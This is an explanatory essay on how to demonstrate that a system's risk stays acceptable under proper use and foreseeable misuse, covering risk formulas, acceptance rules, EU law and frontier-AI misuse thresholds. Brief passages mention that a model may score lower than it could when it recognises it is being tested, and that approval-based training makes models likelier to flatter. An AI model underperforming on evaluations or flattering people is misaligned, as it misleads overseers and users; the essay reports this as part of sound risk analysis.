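# Proving that a system's risk stays acceptable under proper use and misuse

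## What would it mean to prove that a system's risk is acceptable?

Proving that a system's risk is acceptable means showing that it will cause no more harm than a stated limit allows, counting all the relevant ways people will use and misuse it. European law already requires something close to this before a maker may sell machinery or certain AI systems. The process is called conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines it as the process of demonstrating whether a system meets the Act's requirements. Engineers have long made such demonstrations for systems whose parts all follow written rules or well-known physics. The task is harder when part of the system learned its behaviour from examples, and harder still when the user does something the maker never wanted.

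### Harm, hazard and risk

The basic vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), which two international standards bodies wrote for people who draft safety standards. It defines harm as injury to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a spinning blade, or a camera that loses the lane markings in low sun. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often a dangerous event follows, and whether people can still avoid the harm. Putting a blade behind a locked guard makes the risk much smaller, though the hazard is the same.

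Residual risk is the risk that remains once protective measures are in place, and some always remains. *Acceptable Misalignment* (Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a playground. Children will fall whatever the builder does, so the builder limits the height of the fall, softens the ground and removes sharp edges until accidents are rare and minor. Somebody then has to accept the remaining risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) assigns this decision to a "risk owner", who either accepts the risk or spends more on reducing it. In one of its examples, a developer knows that training a language model on human approval makes the model more likely to flatter, and accepts that risk.

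Guide 51 defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and it treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. The public tends to take "safe" to mean protected from every hazard. The guide calls this a misunderstanding and advises writers to avoid the adjective where they can, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes an absolute notion of safety, in which no risk is tolerable, from a relative one, in which a sufficiently low risk is. A single accident refutes a claim of absolute safety, while a claim of relative safety can still hold, but only if someone has specified how low the risk must be. A regulation written in absolute terms may also keep automated vehicles off the road altogether.

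*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) applies the relative definition to AI almost unchanged, defining safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI. A draft European standard of May 2026, which iTeh Standards lists as *AI Risk Management*, widens "harm" to include interference with fundamental rights, so a hiring system that wrongly excludes people can do harm without injuring anyone.

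A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules, such as a network that finds lane markings in a camera image or a language model that answers patients' questions. The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), already lists parts that use machine learning as safety components. Habli identifies two features of learned components that make acceptable risk harder to prove. They are under-specified, meaning there is a gap between what people want from them and the precise requirements their developers work from. They are also opaque, since nobody can readily explain how they arrive at an output. An engineer can take a mechanical interlock apart and see why it holds, but for a network that classifies traffic signs "in all weather conditions" there may be no exact statement of correct behaviour and no readable mechanism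 to compare with one.

### From proper use to attack

A motorway driving assistant, for example, steers and keeps its distance while the driver watches the road, and a camera checks that the driver is watching. Proper use, called "intended use" or "intended purpose" in laws, is use as the maker intends and describes in the instructions. A driver who looks down at a phone, or who uses the assistant on country lanes in the belief that it works there, misuses it unintentionally. A driver who tapes over the camera to stop the warnings misuses it intentionally, but without meaning to harm anyone. Some drivers may want to hurt someone with the car. People outside the car can also cause a crash, by breaking into its software or by putting a sticker on a road sign so that the assistant misreads it.

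No maker can answer for everything in that range. The usual limit is reasonably foreseeable misuse, which Guide 51 defines as use that the supplier did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". A note to the definition extends this to all types of users and mentions children, elderly people and people with disabilities. The AI Act keeps the idea and adds misuse that results from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. This covers cases in which no human misbehaves, such as when one company's software agent sends another company's model requests that the model's maker never planned for. Amendments in 2026 changed other definitions in *Article 3* but not this one.

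The maker has to account for any behaviour it could have predicted, whatever the user's intent. A note in the draft European standard says that reasonably foreseeable misuse can be intentional or unintentional. Taping over the camera is deliberate, but the maker has to plan for it because an impatient driver might do it. The maker is also partly responsible for guarding against outsiders. The machinery regulation requires control systems to withstand, where the risks call for it, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", and the draft standard includes cyber threats among possible hazards. Habli notes that safety practice treats unintended harm as an accident and malicious harm as a security event. A claim about every relevant use has to cover both, because the person the car hits is injured either way. Whether anyone can list all those uses is a separate question.

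### Harm without a fault

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether an AI system may go into service, separates three pathways to harm, only one of which requires a technical fault. A system's maker therefore cannot show that it is safe just by showing that nothing in it goes wrong.

In the failure pathway, the system does something wrong and its safeguards do not contain the error. For example, the assistant fails to detect a stopped lorry and the emergency brake does not prevent a collision. The expected loss is the probability of the failure, times the probability that harm follows despite the safeguards, times the average severity. In the pathway of intended behaviour, the system meets every requirement but somebody still gets hurt. For example, the assistant brakes hard for a tyre in the lane, as its designers specified, and the car is hit from behind. This expected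 loss has no failure factor, so counting failures gives no information about it, and the prover needs evidence about how correct behaviour affects people. In the misuse pathway, a person or another software agent uses the system for a purpose it was not meant for. The expected loss is the probability of an attempt, times the probability that the attempt succeeds against the safeguards, times the severity of a success. Srivastava warns that the probability of an attempt shifts in response to the system and its safeguards, so an estimate holds only for the version and the level of effort that the testers tried.

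A perfect score on a test of requirements therefore bounds the risk from the failure pathway but not from the other two. The pathways can also overlap, as when a driver tapes over the camera and the assistant then fails to detect the lorry. Adding the risks from each pathway would count that crash twice, although the sum would still be a safe upper bound. A prover can avoid double counting by sorting the system's hours of operation by how people are using it, with each hour in exactly one class.

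### The claim as a formula

Let $U$ be the set of those classes of use. The claim that a system's risk is acceptable is then

$$\sum_{u \in U} P(u)\times P(\text{harm}\mid u)\times S(u)\;\le\;T, \quad \text{with stated confidence.}$$

$P(u)$ is the share of operating hours spent on use $u$, $P(\text{harm}\mid u)$ is the probability of harm in an hour of that use, and $S(u)$ is the average severity of the harm when it occurs. The left-hand side is the expected harm per hour of operation, and $T$ is the limit on it. Hours can be replaced by trips, patients or chatbot requests, as long as the unit stays the same throughout. To prove the claim, someone has to supply the set $U$, the limit $T$, a bound for every term and the confidence.

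Leaving a use out of $U$ has the same effect as assuming its risk is zero, and a reader cannot detect the omission from the arithmetic.

The limit $T$ is a social choice, and how people make it is a separate subject. But the proof depends on when they set it, because a maker who tests first and picks the limit afterwards can always pass. Srivastava therefore requires the limit to be set before the test. So does the European Commission's *Article 9*, the AI Act's rule on risk management for high-risk systems, which requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds".

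The share of hours, the probability of harm and the severity each need an upper bound, because a best guess is too low about as often as it is too high. Severity must also be measured on a scale on which amounts can be added, such as people injured or hours of lost service. Damage to a person's dignity or to a company's reputation has no such scale, and Srivastava declines to turn ranks into numbers and average them. A system that threatens both lives and privacy therefore needs several separate claims, some of which will not be sums.

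Confidence is necessary because, as Habli observes, freedom from unacceptable risk is rarely a certainty. In the statistical sense, 95% confidence means that the method, if repeated many times, would produce upper bounds at or above the true value at least 95% of the time. In the Bayesian sense, confidence is the probability that the claim is true, given the evidence and what the prover believed beforehand. Statistical confidence falls when bounds are combined. Three bounds at 95% each guarantee only 85% for all three together, because their 5% chances of error can add up to 15%. Guaranteeing 95% for all three together requires about 98.3% for each.

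### A worked example

The following figures for the motorway assistant are invented only to show the arithmetic. Severity is the same in every row, one serious crash, so the calculation omits it.

| Use (invented figures) | Share of hours | Serious crashes per hour of this use | Contribution to the total, per hour | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper use | 94% | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.94 × 10⁻⁷ | 37% |
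| Inattentive use | 5.9% | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.59 × 10⁻⁷ | 23% |
| Attention monitor defeated | 0.1% | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁷ | 40% |
| All uses | 100% | | 2.53 × 10⁻⁷ | 100% |

Misuse accounts for about 63% of the risk but only 6% of the driving hours. At these rates, a fleet that drives a billion hours a year would have 253 serious crashes: 94 in proper use, 59 with an inattentive driver and 100 with the monitor defeated. A maker who tested only proper use would find one serious crash per ten million hours and underestimate the real rate by a factor of two and a half. Even if the assistant caused no serious crashes in proper use, the fleet would still have 159 a year.

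Suppose the limit $T$ is 3 × 10⁻⁷, another invented figure. The assistant passes if drivers defeat the monitor in 0.1% of hours, but at 0.2% the total rises to about 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ and it fails. The total reaches the limit at about 0.15%. The verdict therefore depends on how often drivers tape over the camera, which the maker can't learn from driving on a test track.

### An acceptable average and an unacceptable use

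Even a passing total can include a worrying risk. An hour with the monitor defeated is a thousand times as dangerous as an hour of proper use and more than three hundred times over the limit, but such hours are so rare that they barely change the total. People in the next lane bear part of that risk without having chosen it.

A stricter form of the claim bounds every use separately:

$$P(\text{harm}\mid u)\times S(u)\;\le\;t \quad \text{for every } u \in U.$$

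With $t$ also at 3 × 10⁻⁷, proper use passes, inattentive use is at about three times the limit, and use with the monitor defeated is at about 330 times the limit. If every use stays within $t$, so does the average over all uses. The strict form therefore implies the aggregate form with the same limit, but the aggregate form does not imply the strict one. The strict form also has a practical advantage, because it omits $P(u)$ and the prover no longer needs to know how common each kind of misuse is.

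Whether a strict claim holds depends on how finely the prover divides the uses. Inattentive use of a car might be split into glancing at the radio, which could pass, and being asleep, which could not. Further division would eventually produce a class in which any car fails, such as being asleep in fog on a bend. The aggregate risk does not change when a class is split. A strict claim therefore means little until the parties have agreed on the classes. For some classes no design will meet the limit, and it is sensible to prevent those uses instead. The machinery regulation requires manufacturers to do this by designing out abnormal use that would create a risk.

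In automated driving, the aggregate form is often called "positive risk balance". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) quotes an industry white paper's definition, which includes having fewer crashes on average than an average human driver. A fleet could achieve this through excellent motorway driving and still be worse than people at noticing pedestrians after dark. Srivastava raises the related objection that an expected loss can be small while a disastrous outcome remains possible. For example, a faulty software update that reached every car on the same morning might add very little to the yearly average. *R-BED* therefore requires at least one severe but plausible scenario for each grave consequence and does not accept good averages as a substitute.

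The AI Act comes close to requiring both forms. Under Article 9, the residual risk of each hazard must be acceptable, and so must the overall residual risk of the system. The draft European standard provides a separate process for setting each criterion but prescribes no level for either. The legal duty is narrower than the formula because it divides risk by hazard rather than by use, and covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. A provider could therefore comply fully without examining the whole sum.

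### Three senses of "prove"

To prove something in mathematics is to deduce it from premises, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) applies this sense of proof to computer programs. In logic, the claim that a program is safe is a $\Pi_1$ statement, roughly a claim that every case in an endless list passes a check. One bad run refutes the claim, and a proof can establish it, but no number of good runs can. Alan Turing's undecidability theorem implies that no single procedure can decide for every program whether it is safe. A particular program can still be proved safe, though some safe programs have no proof within a given mathematical theory. Even when a checking program has accepted a proof, the proof guarantees the safety of the deployed system only under four conditions, including that the checker accepts only genuine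 proofs and that the mathematical definition of "safe" matches what people mean by the word. Whether the definition matches is not itself a mathematical question.

A statistical proof infers a failure rate from observations. *Certified Control* (2021) calls statistical testing the gold standard for products such as pharmaceuticals, because the result does not depend on how the product was designed. The paper also considers this independence the method's main weakness. A tester who ignores the product's structure cannot use it to support the claim and does not target the weakest points, so testing is a poor way to show that a catastrophe has almost no chance of happening. An observed rate also holds only for the conditions that produced it, so crash figures from attentive test drivers are not evidence of how often cars would crash with sleeping drivers.

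In the remaining sense, a case is proved when an official or a board of directors finds the argument good enough to act on. In engineering, such an argument is often a safety case, a structured argument with evidence attached. *Certified Control* says that confidence then depends on the quality of the argument and how far it convinces experts, and concedes that this lacks the scientific basis of statistical testing. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) looks at the smallest step in such an argument, where a person records the judgement that a piece of evidence supports a claim, and proposes checking whether the evidence distinguishes the claim from its opposite. A million crash-free hours on an empty test track fail that check for the motorway assistant, since a dangerous assistant might well have produced them too.

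Arguments can look more deductive than they are. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes one common pattern, in which a developer argues that its system follows a certain safety framework, that no system following the framework poses unacceptable risk, and that the system is therefore acceptable. The logic is valid, but the argument depends entirely on the premise about the framework, which is an empirical claim that still needs evidence. The paper's alternative is to estimate the residual risk and compare it with a threshold, as in the formula above, which relies mainly on statistics.

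A proof for the motorway assistant would have to draw on all of these. Deduction might show that the written part of the monitor's logic sounds an alarm whenever the camera goes dark. Fleet records might bound the crash rates. Neither can establish that three rows are enough to describe what drivers do, so a person has to judge that.

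## How much risk is acceptable, and who decides?

Engineers, courts and regulators have developed several rules for choosing the limit $T$, and these rules can give different results for the same machine. The motorway assistant in the worked example has 253 serious crashes in a billion hours. Suppose that 2.5 million drivers each use it for 400 hours a year, for a total of a billion hours, and that one serious crash in ten kills the driver and nobody else. All the figures in the example are invented.

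### Rules for setting the limit

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, among the established methods of setting a tolerable risk. Under the British case law behind the phrase, a maker must keep adding protection until the cost of the next measure is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose a camera that drivers cannot tape over would prevent 50 of the 100 crashes that happen with the monitor defeated. At €10 per car per year, the camera costs €25 million, or €500,000 per crash prevented. If a serious crash counts as a loss of €1 million, the maker has to fit the camera. At €100 per car, the cost rises to €5 million per crash prevented, and the maker could argue that this is grossly disproportionate, though no statute fixes the ratio.

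The main objection to ALARP is that, on its own, it permits any risk that is expensive enough to remove. British regulators therefore apply ALARP only to a middle band of risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that, for nuclear plants, a risk of death above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 10⁻⁶ is broadly acceptable.

European transport regulation also uses the rule *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. The new assistant fails if the maker's previous one had 200 serious crashes per billion hours and passes if it had 300. The limit therefore depends on the risk people tolerated before, and the rule can't be applied when no earlier system did the same job. Because the comparison is of overall risk, a system can also get worse in one respect if it improves enough in another.

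Minimum endogenous mortality, a rule described in the European railway standard EN 50126, starts from the lowest background death rate of any age group in developed countries. The standard puts this at about 2 × 10⁻⁴ per person per year, for children between 5 and 15. A new technical system may add at most 5% to it, or 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year. A driver who uses the assistant for 400 hours a year runs a risk of about 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ of a serious crash and 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ of dying, just over the limit. At 300 hours a year, the same assistant passes. The rule has the merit of protecting each person instead of an average. But the background death rate doesn't show that a 5% addition is acceptable. If better medicine halved the rate, the limit would also halve for the same car.

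### Better than which driver?

Positive risk balance sets the limit at human performance. If human drivers have 400 serious crashes per billion hours on the same roads, the assistant passes with 253. One difficulty is deciding which humans to compare it with. The average record includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a machine can beat it and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person.

Recent law uses a stricter comparison. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and British roads safer overall. The United Nations body for vehicle rules, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever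 global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A system must pose no unreasonable risk and, UN News (2026) reports, match or exceed a competent human driver. The January draft's wording was "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

Nobody keeps crash statistics for careful and competent drivers as a group, so an authority cannot look up the limit. The UN rules do not give a number either. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, notes that the draft has no single "bright-line performance metric" and emphasizes a safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group similarly told governments in March that the drafts rely more on the maker's safety management system,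 the safety case and monitoring in service. The official who reviews the safety case therefore decides much of what "competent" means.

The regulation is also not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) formally notified governments of the text on 30 July, and the underlying treaty gives them six months to object, so they could still do so in early December.

### Fixed numbers and their units

A fixed limit looks simplest, because the maker compares one estimate with one number. The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, require makers to document that a system is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users. They also suggest an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, which the drafters took from accident data for cars, buses and lorries. A maker may use another measure if it can show an equivalent absence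 of unreasonable risk. If these rules applied to the motorway assistant, it would pass easily, with 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. However, it narrowly fails the minimum endogenous mortality test and also fails the comparison with a good enough predecessor.

In civil aviation, a catastrophic failure condition is one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Its probability should not exceed 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion. European certification guidance for large aircraft bases this figure on past accident rates. Serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, which gave an allowance of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such failures together. The authorities then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance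 equally among them.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, grades each function by safety integrity level. For a function in continuous or frequent use, the level limits dangerous failures per hour. For a function that acts only rarely, such as an emergency shutdown, the level limits the average probability of failure on demand. That probability must be between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ at level 1, and between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ at level 4. The designer picks the level by working out how much risk the function has to remove.

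| Field | What the number limits | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Large civil aircraft | Each catastrophic failure condition | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour |
| IEC 61508, continuous use, level 4 | Dangerous failures of one safety function | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Level 3 | Same | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| Level 2 | Same | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour |
| Level 1 | Same | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per hour |
| EU automated driving (indicative) | Deaths | 10⁻⁷ per hour of operation |
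| Minimum endogenous mortality | One person's risk of death from one system | 10⁻⁵ per year |
| UK nuclear plants | Risk of death | 10⁻⁴ (upper) and 10⁻⁶ (lower) per plant-year |

Aviation and automated driving have the same total allowance, 10⁻⁷, but aviation's is for accidents that can each kill hundreds of people, while automated driving's is for single deaths. Aviation's limit for each failure condition is a hundred times lower because the total is divided among about a hundred such conditions.

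The IEC 61508 numbers limit failures, not harm. In practice, engineers calculate them for random hardware faults, while the standard controls software mainly by prescribing development methods. A level 4 processor would not prevent a network from losing the lane markings in low sun, because that error involves no hardware fault. A more general objection to fixed limits is that a maker can specify 10⁻⁹ without having any means of showing that its system meets it.

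### The EU AI Act leaves the level open

For high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to estimate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider must remove or reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible, control the risks that remain, and give the organisations that deploy the system information and, where appropriate, training. The residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify who decides this or what level of risk is acceptable. In practice the provider decides, and for most of the uses on the Act's high-risk list it also carries out its own conformity assessment.

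The European Commission's 2021 proposal was more explicit about misuse than the final text. It required residual risk to be acceptable when people used the system as intended "or under conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse", and it required the provider to tell users about that risk. In the final text, the sentence on acceptability no longer mentions misuse or telling users. It also refers to "the relevant residual risk" instead of "any residual risk", and a new paragraph excludes risks that the provider cannot reasonably reduce. The provider's duty still covers misuse, since the provider must reduce the risks it has evaluated, and a separate article requires the instructions to describe foreseeable misuse that may create risks. But a regulator seeking to hold a provider to an acceptable level of risk under misuse now has to argue from several provisions together.

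These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. If one unit of a model is lawfully on the market before the relevant date, the provider can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design.

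The legislators blamed the delay partly on missing standards. Only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service keeps up to date. The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, sets no levels of acceptable risk, but the text on iTeh Standards requires "objective criteria for risk acceptability". Providers must take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, and management must set a policy for the criteria. Following a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance. If the draft becomes one unchanged, a provider could choose a lenient criterion, document it properly and benefit from that presumption until an authority challenged it.

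### Misuse of medical devices and machines

Older product laws also let manufacturers set the acceptable level of risk, but they are more specific about how to handle foreseeable misuse. The EU's 2017 medical-device regulation requires manufacturers to evaluate the risks from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and to reduce them as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. Manufacturers must do this first through design, then through protective measures such as alarms, and then through warnings and training. The remaining risk must be acceptable when weighed against the benefit to the patient.

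A patient using an app that calculates insulin doses can easily enter a blood sugar reading in the wrong unit, because countries use two different units whose values differ by a factor of 18. A warning in the leaflet would not be enough if the app could read the meter directly or reject implausible values. Some deliberate misuse counts too, but IEC 62366-1, the usability standard for medical devices, sets apart "abnormal use", a deliberate act that no further reasonable change to the user interface could control.

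The machinery regulation applies the same order of measures and requires the maker to plan for foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Workers who have to clear a jam every hour will be tempted to tie back a guard that takes five minutes to open. ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks on guards, therefore has designers consider why people might defeat an interlock. The best remedy is often a machine that jams less or that workers can clear with the guard in place.

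In 2026 the legislators stopped Article 9 from applying directly to machinery, to avoid duplicate rules. The Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Limits for general-purpose AI

Most of these rules are hard to apply to a general-purpose model because it has no single intended use and no established predecessor. Researchers have proposed limits on expected harm. As in the misuse pathway, the expected yearly loss from each route to harm is the number of attempts times the probability of success times the average harm per success. The model's contribution is the difference between this loss with and without the model, summed over all routes. Such a limit is defined directly in terms of harm, but someone has to estimate every term.

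Developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. For example, OpenAI's 2025 framework rates a model "High" for cyber risk if it can automate complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A developer can test for that before release. But as Ziosi and colleagues explain, capability shows what harm is possible and often leaves out external factors such as who might attack. Two models with the same ability pose different risks if one is open to everyone and the other only to vetted hospitals.

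Marginal risk is the extra risk relative to a chosen baseline. Developers have used human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and their competitors' models as baselines, and these can lead to opposite conclusions. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, the marginal risk of releasing another may be close to zero. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk rises across the industry although each release looks harmless. If each new model is allowed to be 5% riskier than the last, the risk about doubles after 15 releases, even though every release stays within the limit. A baseline fixed at a particular date would prevent this, but it would become less relevant each year.

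### An attempt to put numbers on misuse

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues tried to derive minimum thresholds that all developers could share. For cyber misuse, they began with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided this total among ten kinds of attack, then made assumptions about how many extra attempts a capable model would enable and how often these would succeed.

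For phishing, Anterola and colleagues assumed 80 million attempts a year and a loss of $10,000 per success. They assumed that a model open to the public would add 20% more attempts, of which 12% would succeed, for an extra loss of $19.2 billion. The total for all ten kinds of misuse was $67.9 billion a year. Their reference point was $1 billion, the property-damage figure in a California law on catastrophic AI risk. They used it only as an order of magnitude because the law applies it to a single incident.

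| Who can use the model | Estimated extra harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with the model's weights free to download | $135.8 billion |
| The public, through the developer's service | $67.9 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's staff only | under $0.01 billion |

To get below the reference, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. This target is useful to an auditor, but it depends on inputs that Anterola and colleagues chose themselves, including every factor for how well a form of access keeps attackers out. They treat only the finding for public access as firm, because it holds across the whole range for the cost of cybercrime. Even if defenders' AI cancelled all the extra phishing, fraud and common malware, about $18 billion would remain.

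Their calculation also counts only additional phishing attempts. If the existing attempts succeeded 12% of the time instead of 10%, that alone would add another $16 billion.

On the same assumptions, even a publicly available model that cannot complete a single simulated network attack causes $49.9 billion of extra harm a year, because most of the estimate comes from simple, high-volume crime. A limit of $1 billion would therefore forbid public access to models below any sensible capability threshold as well as those above it. Anterola and colleagues base their proposed threshold on capability rather than the dollar figures. A model crosses it by completing a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network even once within a fixed computing budget. Two models released in April 2026 did this. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10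 at first and 6 of 10 in a later evaluation. OpenAI's framework triggered extra safeguards, while Anthropic's policy at the time had no cyber threshold.

The proposal requires the lower confidence bound on the completion rate to exceed zero, to guard against a lucky run. With the method it specifies, one success in ten gives a lower bound of about 0.25%, so the condition adds no protection. Requiring two or three completions would provide that protection.

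For biological misuse, Anterola and colleagues derived no usable threshold. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there are effectively no attempts to count, nobody has observed a success rate for the whole process, and the casualties are hypothetical. Unlike with cybercrime, later data cannot correct a wrong estimate. Tests of models also cover the process unevenly. On a test of practical virology knowledge, leading models scored about 52%, compared with 22% for experts, but an attacker needs more than knowledge, and physical work and tacit skill remain obstacles.

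Trials that measure how much a model helps people with the overall task come closer to answering the real question. In Anthropic's trials, one model raised scores on written protocols by a factor of 1.82 and a later one by 1.97, just under the preset threshold of 2. The next model seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the rise and the fall may both be due to chance. A model may also score lower than it could if it recognises that it is being tested. No existing evaluation is at once hard enough for current models, validated across companies and complete from start to finish. Anterola and colleagues conclude that experts would first have to estimate AI's effect on each stage. Those estimates could not be checked, because they would concern attacks that have not happened.

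### What developers commit to

Developers' published safety frameworks say little about how much risk they accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On setting a risk tolerance, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the rest scored below 10%.

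None of the twelve frameworks defines acceptable risk as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, but it gives no probability at which such harm becomes unacceptable. No framework sets a substantive numerical target for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had clauses on marginal risk. Anthropic's allowed it to consider weaker safeguards if another developer had released similar capabilities without equivalent protection.

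The scores measure documents, not conduct, so a company with careful internal practices can score badly. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Their criteria are demanding for a young industry, though a company that copied the best existing practice on every point would score 54%. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which may discourage developers from stating numerical limits that they could be fined for exceeding.

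### Harms that do not add up

All the numerical rules assume that harms fit on one scale. Suppose an employer compares two hiring systems on 100,000 qualified applicants, 5,000 of whom have a disability. System A wrongly rejects 2% of everyone, or 2,000 people. System B wrongly rejects 300 of the disabled applicants and 1,600 of the others, or 1,900 people. A limit on total errors favours B, although B wrongly rejects disabled applicants at more than three times the rate of everyone else.

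A separate limit on the ratio between groups would catch this case, but not a system that invades everyone's privacy equally. Ziosi and colleagues find capability thresholds poorly suited to risks to fundamental rights, and report disagreement over whether such harms can be expressed in terms of risk management at all. Lawyers usually apply a different test, which a low probability alone does not satisfy: they ask whether an interference with a right has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim, is proportionate and leaves the essence of the right intact.

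The European Union's 2026 amendments contain such a criterion. Since 2 December 2026, they have banned AI systems made to produce sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that lack reasonable and adequate safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly produce such images. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, taking into account foreseeable misuse and attempts at circumvention. Someone must still judge what reduction is sufficient, but the provider cannot offset harm to victims against other users' enjoyment.

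### Risks that fall on other people

A lower total can also hide an increase in risk for some people. Suppose that 40 of the 400 serious crashes with human drivers injure someone outside the car, and that 80 of the assistant's 253 do. The assistant prevents 147 crashes a year but doubles the danger to people such as motorcyclists and roadside workers. It still meets the criterion of positive risk balance because the total falls. Unlike patients who accept a drug's side effects in the hope of benefiting from it, these people gain nothing from the assistant.

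Some regulators respond with separate limits. The UK's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1 in 1,000 risk of death per year as the most a worker should face, and 1 in 10,000 as the most for members of the public on whom others impose a risk. In the motorway calculation, the same approach would assess the risk to people outside the car separately, with a limit at least as strict as the driver's. The maker would then have to fix the assistant's behaviour around motorcycles before it could count the crashes the assistant prevents elsewhere.

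General-purpose AI separates the two groups further. Phishing, payment fraud and common malware account for about 73% of the cyber harm that Anterola and colleagues estimate, and the victims may never have used the model. Ziosi and colleagues point to proposals for public input, such as panels that include affected groups. Stelling and colleagues found almost no sign of such input in the twelve frameworks, and nearly every company scored zero on seeking outside guidance about how much risk to accept.

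## Can every relevant use and misuse be listed?

To apply the formula, engineers must list the uses in the set $U$, and any use they miss adds zero risk to the sum. They restrict where and how the system may work so that there is less to list, then search methodically through the remaining uses.

### Restricting the domain

An operational design domain is the stated set of conditions under which a system is meant to work. For the motorway assistant, it might be divided motorways with visible lane markings, no ice, and speeds up to 130 km/h. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) treats the domain as a safety envelope against which analysts identify hazards. Evidence that a system is safe inside the envelope does not establish that it is safe outside. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets or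 in a storm.

Defining a domain shortens the list only if something keeps the system inside it. A car with a map and satellite positioning can block the assistant from starting on a country lane. Ice is harder to detect, and a warning in the manual does not prevent drivers from using the assistant on an icy road. If drivers can still switch the assistant on outside the domain, that use stays in $U$ as foreseeable misuse.

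### Searching for hazards

Older methods of hazard analysis look for ways that components can fail. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers ask how each component could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Khlaaf objects to using these hardware techniques on learned components, because the techniques assume that parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software fails systematically, through its design, and a learned model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

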